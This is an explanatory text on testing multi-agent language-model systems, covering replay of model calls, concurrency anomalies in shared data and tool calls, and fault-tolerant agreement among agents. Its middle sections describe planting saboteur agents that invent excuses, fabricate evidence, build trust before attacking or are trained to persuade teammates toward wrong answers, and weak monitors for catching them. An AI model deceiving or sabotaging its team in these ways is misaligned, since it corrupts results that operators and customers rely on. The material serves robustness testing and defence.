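Engineers testing ordinary software can go further and make whole runs repeatable. In deterministic simulation testing, which the makers of the database FoundationDB helped to popularise, the entire system runs inside one program with a simulated clock and network. A random number generator determines which event happens next. The same seed produces the same run, so an engineer can replay a rare failure as often as needed. A 30-second timeout takes almost no real time, because the simulator moves its clock forward.

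A seed can't reproduce the reply of a rented model, so the simulator has to treat each reply as an outside input and save it. The record needs:

- the exact prompt, with its messages in order, and the full reply, including the reason it ended;
- the model version and settings;
- every tool request and response;
- the times and random identifiers that the program used; and
- the order of all deliveries and timeouts.

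A saved reply is valid only while the prompt that produced it stays the same. If a new message order changes an agent's prompt, the tester has to call the model again for that agent, and any later step that uses the new reply may change too. In the coat example, the three workers don't read each other's reports, so the tester can reuse their saved reports in every order and call the model only for the verifier and the decider. Testing eight orders with 40 runs each then takes 640 model calls instead of 1,600.

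If one of the live runs fails, an engineer can use its saved replies to repeat it exactly while fixing the surrounding program. The engineer can't use the saved replies to test whether a new prompt would fix the problem, because the model never replied to that prompt.

### Teams that choose their own work

Timing causes different problems when agents edit the same files. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of one to five agents three programming projects: a mathematics library, an analysis of sales data and a program for drawing vector graphics. Each project had 20 subtasks, each of which was to write one Python function in its own file. The most parallel version had 18 independent subtasks. The mixed version had a chain of ten subtasks, each depending on the one before, and the most serial version had a chain of 16. All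 agents in a team used the same model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

In one experiment, a program assigned the subtasks in advance, while in the other, the agents claimed them as they went. The self-organising teams in the second experiment had three kinds of conflict: agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote files a teammate had written earlier, or attempted a function before the one it depended on existed.

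| Median result | Assigned in advance | Self-organising |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Speed relative to one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Extra time taken by the slowest agent in a round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

The typical self-organising team was slower than a single agent. It did cope better with slow members, because faster agents could take over unclaimed work.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the conflicts, because the advance plan also avoided handovers by giving each dependency chain to a single agent. The failed tests include those that agents ran while still working, so they don't measure the quality of the finished code. On the other hand, only self-organising teams ran out of time. The researchers repeated these runs up to twice and excluded those that still didn't finish, which probably made self-organisation look better than it was.

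Agents overwrote each other's work even though the system locked a file while an agent was writing to it, probably because all agents in a round called their models at the same time, with the same list of unclaimed tasks. By the time an agent wrote to a file, it had already decided what to write without seeing its teammates' latest changes. In one run, three agents claimed the same number-formatting function in the first round. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three.

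### Four concurrency anomalies

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, studies agents that read shared data, spend seconds or minutes generating a reply, and then write their results. Other agents may change the data between the read and the write. Khan defines four anomalies that can result and sets out levels of prevention. Level 0 prevents none of them, and each higher level prevents one more.

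| Level | Anomaly it adds protection against | Example in the shop | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stale generation | The courier corrects the delivery date while the worker is writing, and the report gives the old date | Locks or version checks |
| 2 | Causal cascade | The verifier withdraws its report, but the decision that relied on it stands | Track dependencies and cancel whatever relied on the report |
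| 3 | Tool-effect reordering | The decider asks to record a return and then pay, but the payment happens first | Run the calls one at a time, in the requested order |
| 4 | Phantom tool | The shop removes a payment tool after the decider has chosen it | Check the tool again before use, or keep the version the agent saw |

A fifth anomaly, in which two agents read different copies of the same data, falls outside the levels. The order of the levels is a choice, and developers whose tools never change could reasonably leave out the last one. Khan used a proof checker to prove that a model of the agents' runtime at each level prevents the anomalies assigned to that level. Tests with live agents checked this for only the first two levels.

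A lock reserves data before an agent reads it. A version check lets every agent read, but rejects an agent's write if anything it read has since changed. Each rejection requires about one extra generation. Locks added almost no cost in two of Khan's three workloads, but in the third, where three agents handled a support ticket, they raised the cost by 62% with GPT-4o and 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

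One version check ran only when an agent wrote to the shared store, so it missed stale data in 3 of 100 ticket sessions. In those sessions, an agent read an old ticket and passed the work on without writing to the store. Pipelines that pass conclusions in messages can miss stale data in the same way.

How often stale generation occurs depends on whether agents share data that can change. It appeared in 90 of 100 sessions with a shared workspace and in none of 500 without one. Khan also found no case in 600 of the traces behind MAST, Cemri and colleagues' catalogue of failures. The basic refund pipeline, which passes messages from one agent to the next, is therefore fairly safe from this fault until several agents update the same order record.

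### Reordered tool calls in LangGraph

Khan demonstrated tool-effect reordering in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. When a model outputs several tool calls in one turn, LangGraph's standard component starts them all at once. Khan gave models five tools for launching a database. The tools had to run in order: create the database, set up its structure, load the data, build a search index and open it to live traffic. The prompt didn't include a request for parallel calls.

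GPT-4o-mini batched several calls in one turn in all 30 turns, and their effects happened out of order in 22, including all 18 turns in which it requested all five steps together. Llama 3.2 batched calls in 3 of 30 turns, and the effects were out of order in 2 of those. Claude Haiku 4.5 never batched calls. Updating a pipeline to a different model can therefore make it unsafe, even if the pipeline itself hasn't changed.

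The tools and their running times were simulated, so 22 in 30 is not an estimate of how often this happens in real deployments. But the mechanism is real, because calls were reordered only when the running times differed. The fastest call then took effect first, and in some runs the system opened traffic to a database that did not exist yet.

The reordering did not appear in the conversation log, because LangGraph returned the results in the order of the requests in all 33 turns with several calls, including the 24 in which the effects were out of order. A tester should therefore inspect outside records, such as the payments ledger, and delay the first tool, since a test with equally fast tools would pass. Running the calls one at a time, in the order requested, removed the reordering in all 33 turns, but each call had to wait for the previous one to finish.

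### What locks and versions leave unsettled

Locks, version checks and sequencing don't depend on what the data means, which is why Khan could prove that they work, but also why they can't distinguish conflicts that matter from those that don't. Khan took cases in which an agent had read a value before another agent filled it in, gave the agent the later value instead, and checked whether its decision changed. It changed in all 43 cases for an agent reviewing a document, in 18 of 33 for an engineer agent resolving a ticket, and in none of 100 for an editor agent writing its own text. Rejecting the editor's work as stale would have wasted a model call every time.

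A lock can determine which agent writes the number-formatting function, but not whether the function should use two decimal places or three. Running calls in sequence preserves the order in which the model issued them, even if that order opens traffic before creating the database. If one agent emails the customer to promise a refund while another marks the order as refused, neither a lock nor a version check detects the contradiction, because the agents have touched different records. The tester has to compare the email with the order record.

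All eight orders of the coat reports satisfy even level 4. No agent has read stale data, no tool has disappeared, and every effect happens in the order requested. If the decider refuses the refund in seven of these orders and pays it in the other one, the fault is in how it weighs the evidence, and only a test that varies the order of the reports will find it.

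## Planting agents that err or deceive

Besides losing, altering or reordering the messages between agents, a tester can plant an agent that errs or deceives. The first assumption, that a correct node follows a known program, is hard to apply in such a test. An agent's program is largely a prompt, and an agent can follow its prompt exactly and still be wrong.

### Three ways to plant an agent

In the refund pipeline, the tester could make the worker recommend the £80 refund in any of these ways:

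- *Rewrite its output.* The worker reports that the coat arrived 41 days ago, and an interceptor changes this to 11 days. The worker now resembles a clumsy colleague who misreads a number.
- *Change its instructions.* The worker's prompt now gives the refund period as 60 days. This represents a misconfigured agent, which does the wrong thing because somebody told it to.
- *Give it another goal.* The prompt tells the worker to get refunds paid without arousing suspicion. This represents a hostile agent.

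The three workers respond differently when the verifier objects. The clumsy worker checks the database again and reports 41 days, unless the interceptor intervenes again. The misconfigured worker still reports 60 days. The hostile worker can invent an excuse, such as claiming that the parcel spent a month with a neighbour. A test can't reveal these differences if no agent questions the worker.

### Sincere mistakes and the older fault classes

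An agent that gives a wrong answer in good faith hasn't crashed, since it replies on time and keeps working. Byzantine faults include honest mistakes, but the category fits them poorly. A Byzantine node departs from its specification, while a misconfigured agent follows the one it was given. Guarantees about Byzantine faults also count faulty nodes, which treats being faulty as a lasting property of a node, but an agent may get one question wrong and the next one right.

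Researchers disagree about whether an agent that errs without intending to deceive is Byzantine. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, classify an agent as Byzantine even if it follows the protocol but answers wrongly, because other agents can't distinguish its messages from a liar's. They add that it may be Byzantine only temporarily, since discussion can correct it. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, count an agent that hallucinates as honest, provided its errors stay within the range predicted by a known probability distribution.

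The choice of definition changes *f*, the number of faulty nodes a system has to tolerate. One team that Lee and colleagues tested had four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary. Three of the seven are Byzantine by their definition, but only one is by Jo and Park's if the weak agents make only ordinary mistakes. Under the classical rule of 3*f* + 1 nodes, the team would need ten agents by the first definition and four by the second.

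### Team structures with one bad member

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made an early comparison of team structures, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They planted one faulty agent at a time in six systems that wrote code, solved arithmetic puzzles, translated sentences or judged texts. One of their tools, AutoInject, rewrites messages, by default putting errors into a fifth of the lines or sentences. The other, AutoTransform, has a model rewrite an agent's instructions so that the agent still does its job but adds errors that the other agents are unlikely to notice.

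Linear teams, in which messages flow one way, lost 23.7 points out of 100 on average. Flat teams, in which agents talk to one another as equals, lost 10.5. Hierarchical teams, in which a higher agent oversees others, lost 5.5.

Hierarchy may not explain the result. Zhou and colleagues' Hierarchical pipeline failed about as often as their Sequential one, but its supervisor depended on a single worker. Huang, Zhou and colleagues attribute their result to the fact that several agents in their hierarchical teams attempted the same subtask and the higher agent could compare their answers. The comparison is also limited outside code generation, where it includes only one linear system and one flat one. *ACIArena* (2026), which put one malicious agent into each of seven systems, concludes that topology alone is not enough to judge robustness, and that roles and the trust between agents matter too.

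In the same experiments, agents with rewritten instructions sometimes made no errors because the errors had to be stealthy. Others stopped the sabotage when colleagues asked them to correct their work. These failures occurred mainly with GPT-3.5, and the loss from rewritten instructions rose from 11.4 points with GPT-3.5 to 18.2 with GPT-4o. A tester therefore has to check in the trace that the planted agent erred, because a team can look robust when the agent failed to sabotage it.

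Obvious errors can even lead agents to fix other mistakes. In one run, a program for Fibonacci numbers already contained a mistake when AutoInject added another. A second agent noticed the new one and asked for a correction, and the rewrite fixed both. In another run, an agent spotted a bug in a short function, but accepted the same code when it included a comment saying that the bug had been fixed. A planted agent that explains away its errors is therefore a harder test than one that only makes them.

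### MAS-FIRE

MAS-FIRE, a framework Jia and colleagues released in February 2026, covers a wider range of faults. It includes 15 fault types and three ways to inject them.

| Injection mechanism | Faults |
|---|---|
| Change a prompt | An agent gets two conflicting roles; an agent must trust a colleague blindly; the task contradicts itself; the task is vague |
| Rewrite what an agent produces or remembers | Unworkable plan; missing key information; lost conversation history; over-compressed context; invented facts; wrong tool; wrong values in a tool call; badly formatted tool call |
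| Reroute messages | A message returns to its sender; a message arrives many times; a message goes to agents it doesn't concern |

Jia and colleagues tested three systems, each with GPT-5 and with DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT, which passes work along a line of software roles, was tested on 164 short programming problems. Table-Critic answered 400 questions about tables, using a judge agent that sends faulty answers back for repair. Camel pairs a "user" agent with an assistant, and its 251 tasks involved shopping on a simulated website. Without injected faults, Camel solved only 37.8% of its tasks with GPT-5 and 33.0% with DeepSeek-V3, so its robustness scores are based on fewer than 100 tasks per model.

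With planning faults, Table-Critic still solved more than 89% of the tasks it solved without them, whichever model it used. For MetaGPT, that share fell as low as 44%. This is probably because Table-Critic's judge can reject a bad result and start another attempt, while each role in MetaGPT builds on the plan it receives. But the two systems were also given different tasks, and a broken plan for reading a table may be easier to repair than one for writing a program.

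MetaGPT scored over 93% with rerouted messages because ordinary code removes duplicates and discards messages that a role hasn't subscribed to, so the agents never have to judge them. Only MetaGPT was tested this way, because the other two systems have no separate message layer to disturb. MetaGPT also kept over 90% of its tasks when key information went missing, against about 67% for Camel, because later agents could find the information in a shared pool of messages. Which faults a linear team can withstand therefore depends on its safeguards.

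### An instruction to trust a colleague

The most surprising result is that blind trust did more harm with the stronger of two models. In Table-Critic, Jia and colleagues told the judge to trust the answering agent unconditionally and then put errors into that agent's reasoning. With GPT-5, the system still solved only 6.3% of the tasks it had solved without the errors, compared with 70.6% with the weaker DeepSeek-V3. Based on the success rates without faults, that is 22 of 348 tasks for GPT-5 and 221 of 313 for DeepSeek-V3.

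Jia and colleagues attribute the result to GPT-5 obeying the corrupted instruction, while DeepSeek-V3 often checked the reasoning anyway. GPT-5's judge was correct and DeepSeek-V3's faulty if the judge's specification is its prompt, but the reverse is true if the specification is what the designer wanted from a judge. The prompt can't serve as the specification here because it is both the agent's program and the place where the fault lies. A test therefore needs a separate statement of correct behaviour.

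The result is about obedience and doesn't show that GPT-5 is worse at spotting errors. When MetaGPT's agents received invented facts, with no order to believe them, GPT-5 kept 45.3% of tasks and DeepSeek-V3 kept 23.3%. The result also isn't a reason to choose a disobedient judge, since a model that ignores a bad instruction may also ignore a good one, such as the rule to refuse refunds after 30 days. A simpler protection against tampering is available because the shop holds the approved text of every prompt. Before each run, a program can use a checksum to compare the prompt in use with the original. This check won't help if the approved prompt was wrong from the start.

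Each task ran only once, but a gap of 64 points over more than 300 tasks per model is too large to be luck. The single trials do leave smaller losses uncertain, such as Table-Critic's under planning faults. Two models also aren't enough to establish a trend, since GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 come from different companies and differ in much besides capability. Both are well behind current models, which may respond differently to a suspicious instruction. The reversal also occurred in only one system, while MetaGPT and Camel fell to 0% under blind trust.

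The evidence for the explanation is weaker than for the gap. Jia and colleagues report that the judge accepted the faulty reasoning in about 93.68% of GPT-5's failed cases. Exactly the same percentage of tasks failed, so the figure may not be a separate count of the judge's decisions. Running the same errors with the judge's original prompt would show how much the instruction to trust contributed to the failures.

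### Mistaken and deceptive agents in a mixture of models

Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) found in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* that hostile agents did far more harm than mistaken ones. They studied a "mixture of agents", in which three models answer a question, three more read those answers and write their own, and a final model, the aggregator, combines the results. In their reading test, the six agents could read a long passage, while the aggregator saw only the agents' arguments.

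The study used two kinds of planted agent. A "promoter" has the same instructions as an honest agent but starts from a wrong answer, so it argues for the error in good faith. An "opposer" also argues against the right answer and may make up evidence. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as aggregator, accuracy was as follows.

| Planted agents out of six | Promoters | Opposers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 97.4% |
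| One | 96.4% | 87.8% |
| Three | 78.6% | 39.2% |
| Six | 27.2% | 8.2% |

The same model scored 46.2% without the passage or any advice, so with three opposers the advice was worse than none. A tester who planted a single promoter would see a loss of one point and might call the team robust.

The damage was greatest when each agent had only part of the passage, so honest agents couldn't check what the deceiver wrote. In the worst case, with a Mixtral model as aggregator, one opposer cut accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%. Wolf and colleagues then withheld the planted agent's message from the aggregator, which also removed its part of the passage. Accuracy rose by 15 to 45 points, depending on the aggregator and the kind of planted agent, so the team would have done better if that agent had crashed.

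One deceptive agent lowered the mixture's score from 49.2% to 37.9% on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that measures how often a judge prefers a system's answers to GPT-4's. The aggregator alone scored 38.1%, so the deceptive agent eliminated the entire benefit of using a team.

Nobody seems to have repeated this exact experiment with newer models, but three 2026 studies come close. *Agent Q-Mix* (2026) made one of three agents give wrong answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, with the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Accuracy fell by 2.9 points in the study's own system and by up to 10 points in others. These figures fit a test of about 70 questions, where 2.9 points is two questions, so the ranking of the systems is unreliable.

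*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested a chain in which an attacker misleads a worker, and the worker reports its conclusion to an aggregator in good faith. Five aggregators, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, gave the wrong answer 94.7% to 98.0% of the time. The attacker couldn't mislead GPT-5.5 or Opus 5 directly, but as aggregators these two models saw only the worker's report. When they also received the source document, their errors fell to zero. In the shop, a better model as the decider would not help much unless it could see the order record.

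Models sometimes follow bad advice even when they have the information to reject it. In *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026), six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, chose between websites, second-hand goods or code changes while an adviser argued for a bad choice. The models could see the options themselves, but success still fell by 40.6 percentage points on average. The same models could recognise bad advice when asked to rate the recommended actions from −1 to 1, giving the harmful ones −0.47 and the helpful ones 0.54.

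Robinson and colleagues recovered 36.4 of the lost points by splitting the judgement between two model calls. One rated the recommended action without seeing the argument for it, the other chose an action independently, and a formula weighed the two results. The same procedure lowered the score by 17.2 points when the adviser was helpful. The test used only 24 tasks, and the adviser was an outsider, whom a model might trust less than a teammate.

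### Whether a prompted saboteur resembles a real adversary

An agent prompted to sabotage its team is a weak stand-in for a real adversary. It may fail to make the errors it was told to make, as some of Huang, Zhou and colleagues' agents did, or its model may refuse to attack. It also hasn't studied the other agents, so a team that withstands it may still fail against an attacker who has spent weeks finding out which arguments work.

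Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much persistence helps an attacker, though their attacker was an outsider instead of a planted member. Three models attacked one another in 21 scenarios. Depending on the defender, attackers succeeded in 0% to 1% of contests on the first attempt and in 7.9% to 16.8% within 15 attempts. Learning mattered more than repetition. In a smaller test, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers without that history won none in the same number of attempts.

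The defender in the main test kept no memory of earlier attempts. In another small test, letting it keep its memory lowered the success rate from 57.4% to 31.5%. In a team with a shared conversation, the other agents can remember a planted agent's earlier attempts, so the tester should not clear their memory between attempts unless the real pipeline does.

One reply to the objection is to plant an agent that adapts. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, trained one on about 3,000 recorded debates. They first built a model that predicts how the honest agents respond to a message, then trained the planted agent against these simulated agents, rewarding it for moving them to a chosen wrong answer. In a live debate, the planted agent drafts several messages, predicts the effect of each and sends the one that should work best.

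Three honest agents answered 68.9% of questions correctly with no insider. Adding an insider that was prompted but not trained cut this to 61.0%, and a trained insider cut it to 25.4%, so a test with only the prompted insider would have missed most of the harm. A monitoring model identified the trained insider in 13.0% of debates, but it also accused some agent in 20.5% of debates with no insider, so it was of little use. All of these were small open models, and the insider knew its colleagues' prompts, so the figures don't carry over directly to a team of frontier models.

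Training doesn't always help. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, had agents try to agree on a position along a line. They agreed in 95% of games without an attacker, 86% with a prompted one and 83% with a trained one, and the trained attacker did worse than the prompted one in five of ten groupings. It could choose a position, but a template supplied its words. In a later version of the game, Ju and colleagues' insider did more damage when it learned its messages as well. (In a related game, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, found that groups with planted agents mostly failed by reaching no decision.)

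*MiniRep* (2026) includes adaptive attackers that behave honestly until they have built up a reputation, and groups that change which member attacks. Neither strategy can appear in a test that gives a new team a single task, so the tester needs to give the same agents a series of tasks.

Defences also need testing against attackers that adapt to them. Ju and colleagues trained the honest agents to resist the insider, and accuracy under attack returned to 68.8%. But they did not then retrain the insider against these agents, so the figure only measures resistance to an attacker that hasn't adapted.

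Testers can also report the worst case beside the average, since an average over all scenarios hides a model's particular weaknesses and a hostile agent can choose where to attack. In Jain and colleagues' tests, attackers beat Claude Opus 4.6 in 7.9% of contests overall, but in 9 of 15 when it had to protect a password. Gemini 2.5 Pro was weak against forged claims of authority, which never worked on Claude Opus 4.6 in the same tests.

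The worst result from many small tests is partly bad luck, so the tester should run that case again and report the new figure. When Jain and colleagues reran the password scenario, the rate fell from 60% to 50%, still more than six times the overall average. The worst case also depends on how thoroughly the tester searched. Combining three attacking models uncovered about twice as many successful attacks as the best model alone, but used three times as many contests.

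Replaying saved attacks is a poor substitute for testing with a live planted agent after the model changes. Jain and colleagues replayed message sequences that had already succeeded, and these worked again in 67.2% of trials against the same model but in only 11.8% against a different one. A team that replaces the model behind its verifier and reruns its old attacks will probably see far fewer succeed, even if the new verifier is just as easy to deceive in other ways.

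## Testing whether agents can agree when some are faulty

A team can tolerate a planted faulty agent if enough of the others agree on the right answer and act on it. Distributed systems engineers worked out decades ago how many agents this takes. Their results assume that correct agents follow a known program and that anyone can tell whether two answers are equal. Neither assumption necessarily holds for language models, so a tester has to find out which results still apply.

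### Why it takes four agents to survive one traitor

Suppose the shop has *n* verifiers, up to *f* of them faulty, and no central program to count their votes. Each verifier sends its vote to all the others and acts once a quorum (the required number of votes) agrees. Faulty verifiers may never vote, so if the quorum is larger than *n* − *f*, the others may wait forever. Liveness therefore requires a quorum of at most *n* − *f*.

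Safety requires that "pay" and "refuse" can't both reach the quorum. Any two groups of *n* − *f* verifiers have at least

2(*n* − *f*) − *n* = *n* − 2*f*

members in common. A correct verifier votes the same way to everyone, so one correct verifier in the overlap is enough to rule out conflicting decisions. In the worst case all *f* faulty verifiers are in the overlap, so it has to contain more than *f* members. That gives *n* − 2*f* > *f*, and the smallest team that satisfies it has *n* = 3*f* + 1 members.

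With four verifiers and one traitor, the quorum is three. Suppose verifiers A and B vote to pay, C votes to refuse, and the traitor D votes both ways. "Pay" gets three votes and "refuse" gets two, so only "pay" reaches the quorum. With three verifiers, the quorum has to be two, because one may stay silent. If A votes to pay and B votes to refuse, the traitor can vote "pay" to A and "refuse" to B, and both decisions reach the quorum. A then pays the customer, and B writes to say that the shop has refused.

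This argument requires each correct verifier to stick to one vote, and a language agent can break that requirement without any deception. If a vote seems lost and the program calls the model again, the model may return "refuse" after first returning "pay", and some colleagues may already have received the first vote. The program should save the first vote and resend it. A tester can check this by dropping the confirmation of a vote, as with the kettle refund.

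### How the number depends on who counts

The figure of 3*f* + 1 applies to agents that have to agree among themselves. Other arrangements need fewer.

| Who decides | Agents needed to survive *f* faulty ones | If *f* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The agents, with unsigned messages | 3*f* + 1 | 4 |
| The agents, with signed messages but no known limit on delays | 3*f* + 1 | 4 |
| The agents, with signed messages and a known limit on delays | 2*f* + 1 | 3 |
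| A trusted program that counts comparable answers | 2*f* + 1 | 3 |
| A trusted program, if faulty agents only stop and it can tell | *f* + 1 | 2 |

The overlap argument covers the case where messages can take any amount of time. Without signatures, three verifiers aren't enough even if every message arrives promptly. If C sends A a vote to pay and B a vote to refuse, A and B can tell each other what they received, but A can't tell whether C sent contradictory votes or B is lying about what C sent.

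Signatures let B show A the vote that C signed, but this solves the problem only if message delays have a known limit. Otherwise, A never knows whether a contradictory vote is still on its way. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) assumes unforgeable signatures but still requires 3*f* + 1 agents, because its network has no known limit on delays. DecentLLMs, the system in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, assumes signatures and a known maximum delay, and requires only an honest majority.

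Agreement is easier still when a single trusted program counts the votes. It receives every vote, so a planted agent can't send different votes to different counters, and *f* + 1 correct answers outvote *f* wrong ones. This works only if the correct agents all give the right answer, in a form that the program recognises as the same.

### Whether a wrong answer counts as a crash

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Lyzr, describes a system that splits a task into small steps and runs each step five times, on different models if possible. The system groups similar answers and accepts the largest group if it contains at least 60% of them. Otherwise it adds runs four at a time, up to 13 in total. Patel and colleagues argue that 2*f* + 1 agents are enough to tolerate *f* faulty ones because a model's errors are crash faults, meaning that they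 aren't deliberate attempts to defeat the vote.

The figure of 2*f* + 1 agents is correct for the Six Sigma Agent, but the reason given for it is wrong. A crashed agent casts no vote, whereas an agent that errs votes for a wrong answer. If errors were crashes that the program could detect, two agents would be enough to tolerate one failure, since any answer that arrived would be correct. But when two agents give different answers, the program can't tell which is right. Crash-tolerant protocols for servers need 2*f* + 1 nodes because any two majorities share at least one node and no node sends false messages. The Six Sigma Agent can manage with 2*f* + 1 because a central program counts the votes.

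If the design's safety depends on a trusted counter, the counter needs testing too. Here, the counter uses one model to group the answers by similarity and another to pick the best answer from the winning group, so it is more than a simple program. Two replies that differ only in the refund amount could easily be grouped together. A tester could feed in five nearly identical replies, one with a different amount, and see which one is picked.

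The paper's headline figure is 3.4 wrong answers per million, the target of the quality-control method the paper is named after. Patel and colleagues calculated this figure from a formula for independent errors, with each run wrong 5% of the time. For 13 runs, the formula actually gives about 1.0 per million. To demonstrate a rate of 3.4 per million by testing, they would need about 880,000 consecutive error-free runs.

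The acceptance rule also undermines the figure. Three matching answers out of five meet the 60% threshold, so the system accepts a 3–2 split without adding runs. Under the same formula, at least three of five runs are wrong in about 1,160 cases per million. The paper assumes that wrong answers seldom match, but a question such as whether to pay a refund has only one wrong answer, so all the wrong runs match. If several models share the same errors, which the paper's own formula for correlated errors allows for, the rate is about 4,000 per million even with 13 runs.

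### Groups that never decide

Language agents can fail to agree even when no agent is trying to prevent it. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (March 2026) gave each agent a random starting number from 0 to 50 and asked the group to settle on one. In each round, every agent proposed a number with a short justification, read the other proposals and voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two thirds of all agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. An agreement was valid only if all the honest agents held the same number and an honest agent had started with it.

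Only 41.6% of the 600 runs without a planted agent ended in valid agreement, even though no agent had a reason to prefer one number to another. The rate was 67.4% for the larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, and 15.8% for the smaller, Qwen3-8B. It also fell as groups grew, from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16.

Warning agents about traitors made valid agreement less likely when no traitors were present. With the larger model, groups reached valid agreement in 75.4% of runs when the prompt didn't mention traitors and in 59.1% when it said some might exist. The warned groups also took about twice as long. Adding such a warning to every prompt could prevent more valid agreements than it saves, so it is worth measuring its effect in runs without faulty agents.

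Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four planted agents to eight honest ones, with 25 runs per setting. The groups rarely agreed on an invalid number. Nearly all the added failures were timeouts, so the groups lost liveness but mostly kept safety. Groups with up to three planted agents still had at least 3*f* + 1 members, but those with four had 12 members, one fewer than the 13 this formula gives.

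The rules of the game probably caused some of these timeouts. With three planted agents, there are 11 agents and stopping takes eight votes, so if the planted agents refuse to stop, all eight honest agents have to vote to stop in the same round. The same is true with four planted agents. Also, according to one line of the honest agents' prompt, they could win only if all agents proposed the same number, although elsewhere the prompt required this only of the honest agents. An agent that followed that line literally would not vote to stop while a planted agent was proposing a different number.

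In Berdoz and colleagues' simulation, every message arrived in the round in which an agent sent it, so a 1985 theorem about networks with unlimited delays doesn't explain the timeouts. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) summarises the theorem as showing that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision in such a network if even one node may fail.

### Dropping the highest and lowest numbers

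In an old technique for agreeing on a number, each agent sorts the numbers it has received, drops the *f* highest and the *f* lowest, and uses only the rest.

Suppose seven agents have to agree and two of them are planted, so *f* = 2. The honest agents hold the values 21, 22, 24, 25 and 27. The table shows what an honest agent computes if it averages the remaining values.

| The two planted numbers | Numbers kept | Average kept | Average of all seven |
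|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 24, 25, 27 | 25.3 | 31.3 |
| 0 and 0 | 21, 22, 24 | 22.3 | 17.0 |
| 27 and 27 | 24, 25, 27 | 25.3 | 24.7 |

A planted number survives the filter only if at least two other numbers are as high or higher and at least two others are as low or lower. The other planted agent can supply only one of them on either side, so each side has at least one honest number. Any surviving number therefore lies within the range of the honest numbers.

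The filter also limits the damage when the planted agents send different numbers to different agents. If they send 50 to one honest agent and 0 to another, those two agents' plain averages end up 14.3 apart, more than the honest agents' original spread of 6. With the filter, the averages end up 3 apart, and further rounds can bring them closer.

The filter keeps the result within the range of the honest agents' proposals, but a planted agent can still shift it within that range. In the last row of the table, a planted agent that proposes 27 looks exactly like an honest one, yet it pulls the result above the honest average of 23.8. If the honest proposals are far apart, a planted agent can shift the result a long way.

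*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, June 2026) applied this filter to language agents. Fifteen honest agents, all running a small 3-billion-parameter Llama model, had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50 while planted agents pushed towards the two ends of the range. In one set of tests, with two or four planted agents and three temperature settings, the groups agreed in 0% to 80% of trials without the filter and in 90% to 100% with it. With six planted agents and no filter, they never agreed, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

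In practice nobody knows how many agents are faulty, so Anand and Pappas also set the filter for six faulty agents when there were actually none, two or four. The groups agreed in every trial. Without the filter, they agreed in 60% of trials with no faulty agents, 30% with two and 20% with four. The filter helped even when no agents were faulty, which suggests that much of its benefit has little to do with deception. It drops six numbers from each end, which removes most of the disagreement before the model reads anything. Each agent then sees only the middle two or three of 15 proposals and is prompted to move towards the bulk of them.

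The size of the effect is uncertain because these tests had only ten trials per setting, compared with 30 in the main experiment. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 72%. The filter is also designed to remove pushing towards the extremes. Anand and Pappas use this to explain why it kept working even when there were too many planted agents for the theorem to apply. The filter added little on a sparser network that was already robust without it.

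### What the theorem covers

Anand and Pappas note that groups without the filter failed even in cases where the theory guarantees that agreement is possible. This doesn't contradict the theory, which establishes that, with at least 3*f* + 1 agents, there is an algorithm that always reaches agreement. The agents were not given that algorithm, only a prompt that asked them to propose a number that would help.

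The task is easy for a program. The 3*f* + 1 requirement exists because a faulty node can send different messages to different nodes, but in both studies a planted agent had to send all its colleagues the same message. When everyone can see everyone else's number, all the honest agents have the same list, and a program that takes the middle number would bring them into agreement in a single round, however many planted agents there were. The first assumption, that a correct node follows a known program, therefore matters a great deal here. Developers can satisfy it by having ordinary code carry out the agreement procedure and asking the models only for their votes.

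The two studies also define valid agreement differently, so their percentages aren't comparable. Anand and Pappas require only that the honest agents end with the same number, even if a planted agent suggested it. Berdoz and colleagues require that the number be one an honest agent started with, which no algorithm can guarantee. Suppose nine agents announce nine different numbers and one agent is planted. Whichever number the rule selects could be the planted agent's. The 3*f* + 1 theorem guarantees something weaker, that if all the honest agents start with the same value, they will decide on it.

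Neither study tested whether groups agree on something true, because no number was more correct than another. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) simulated populations of up to 10,000 agents and found that, with four of the eight models tested, the populations confidently adopted false claims.

### Deciding whether two answers are the same

When agents answer with numbers, a filter can discard the highest and lowest values, but written answers have no such order. A program that compares text would also count "outside the refund window" and "returned too late" as two different answers.

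A team could ask another model to decide whether the agents agree. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* uses a model as a strict judge of consensus, instructed to accept abbreviations and different phrasing but not different dates or numbers. The outcome of every vote then depends on one fallible agent, and a deceiver can tailor its messages to that agent.

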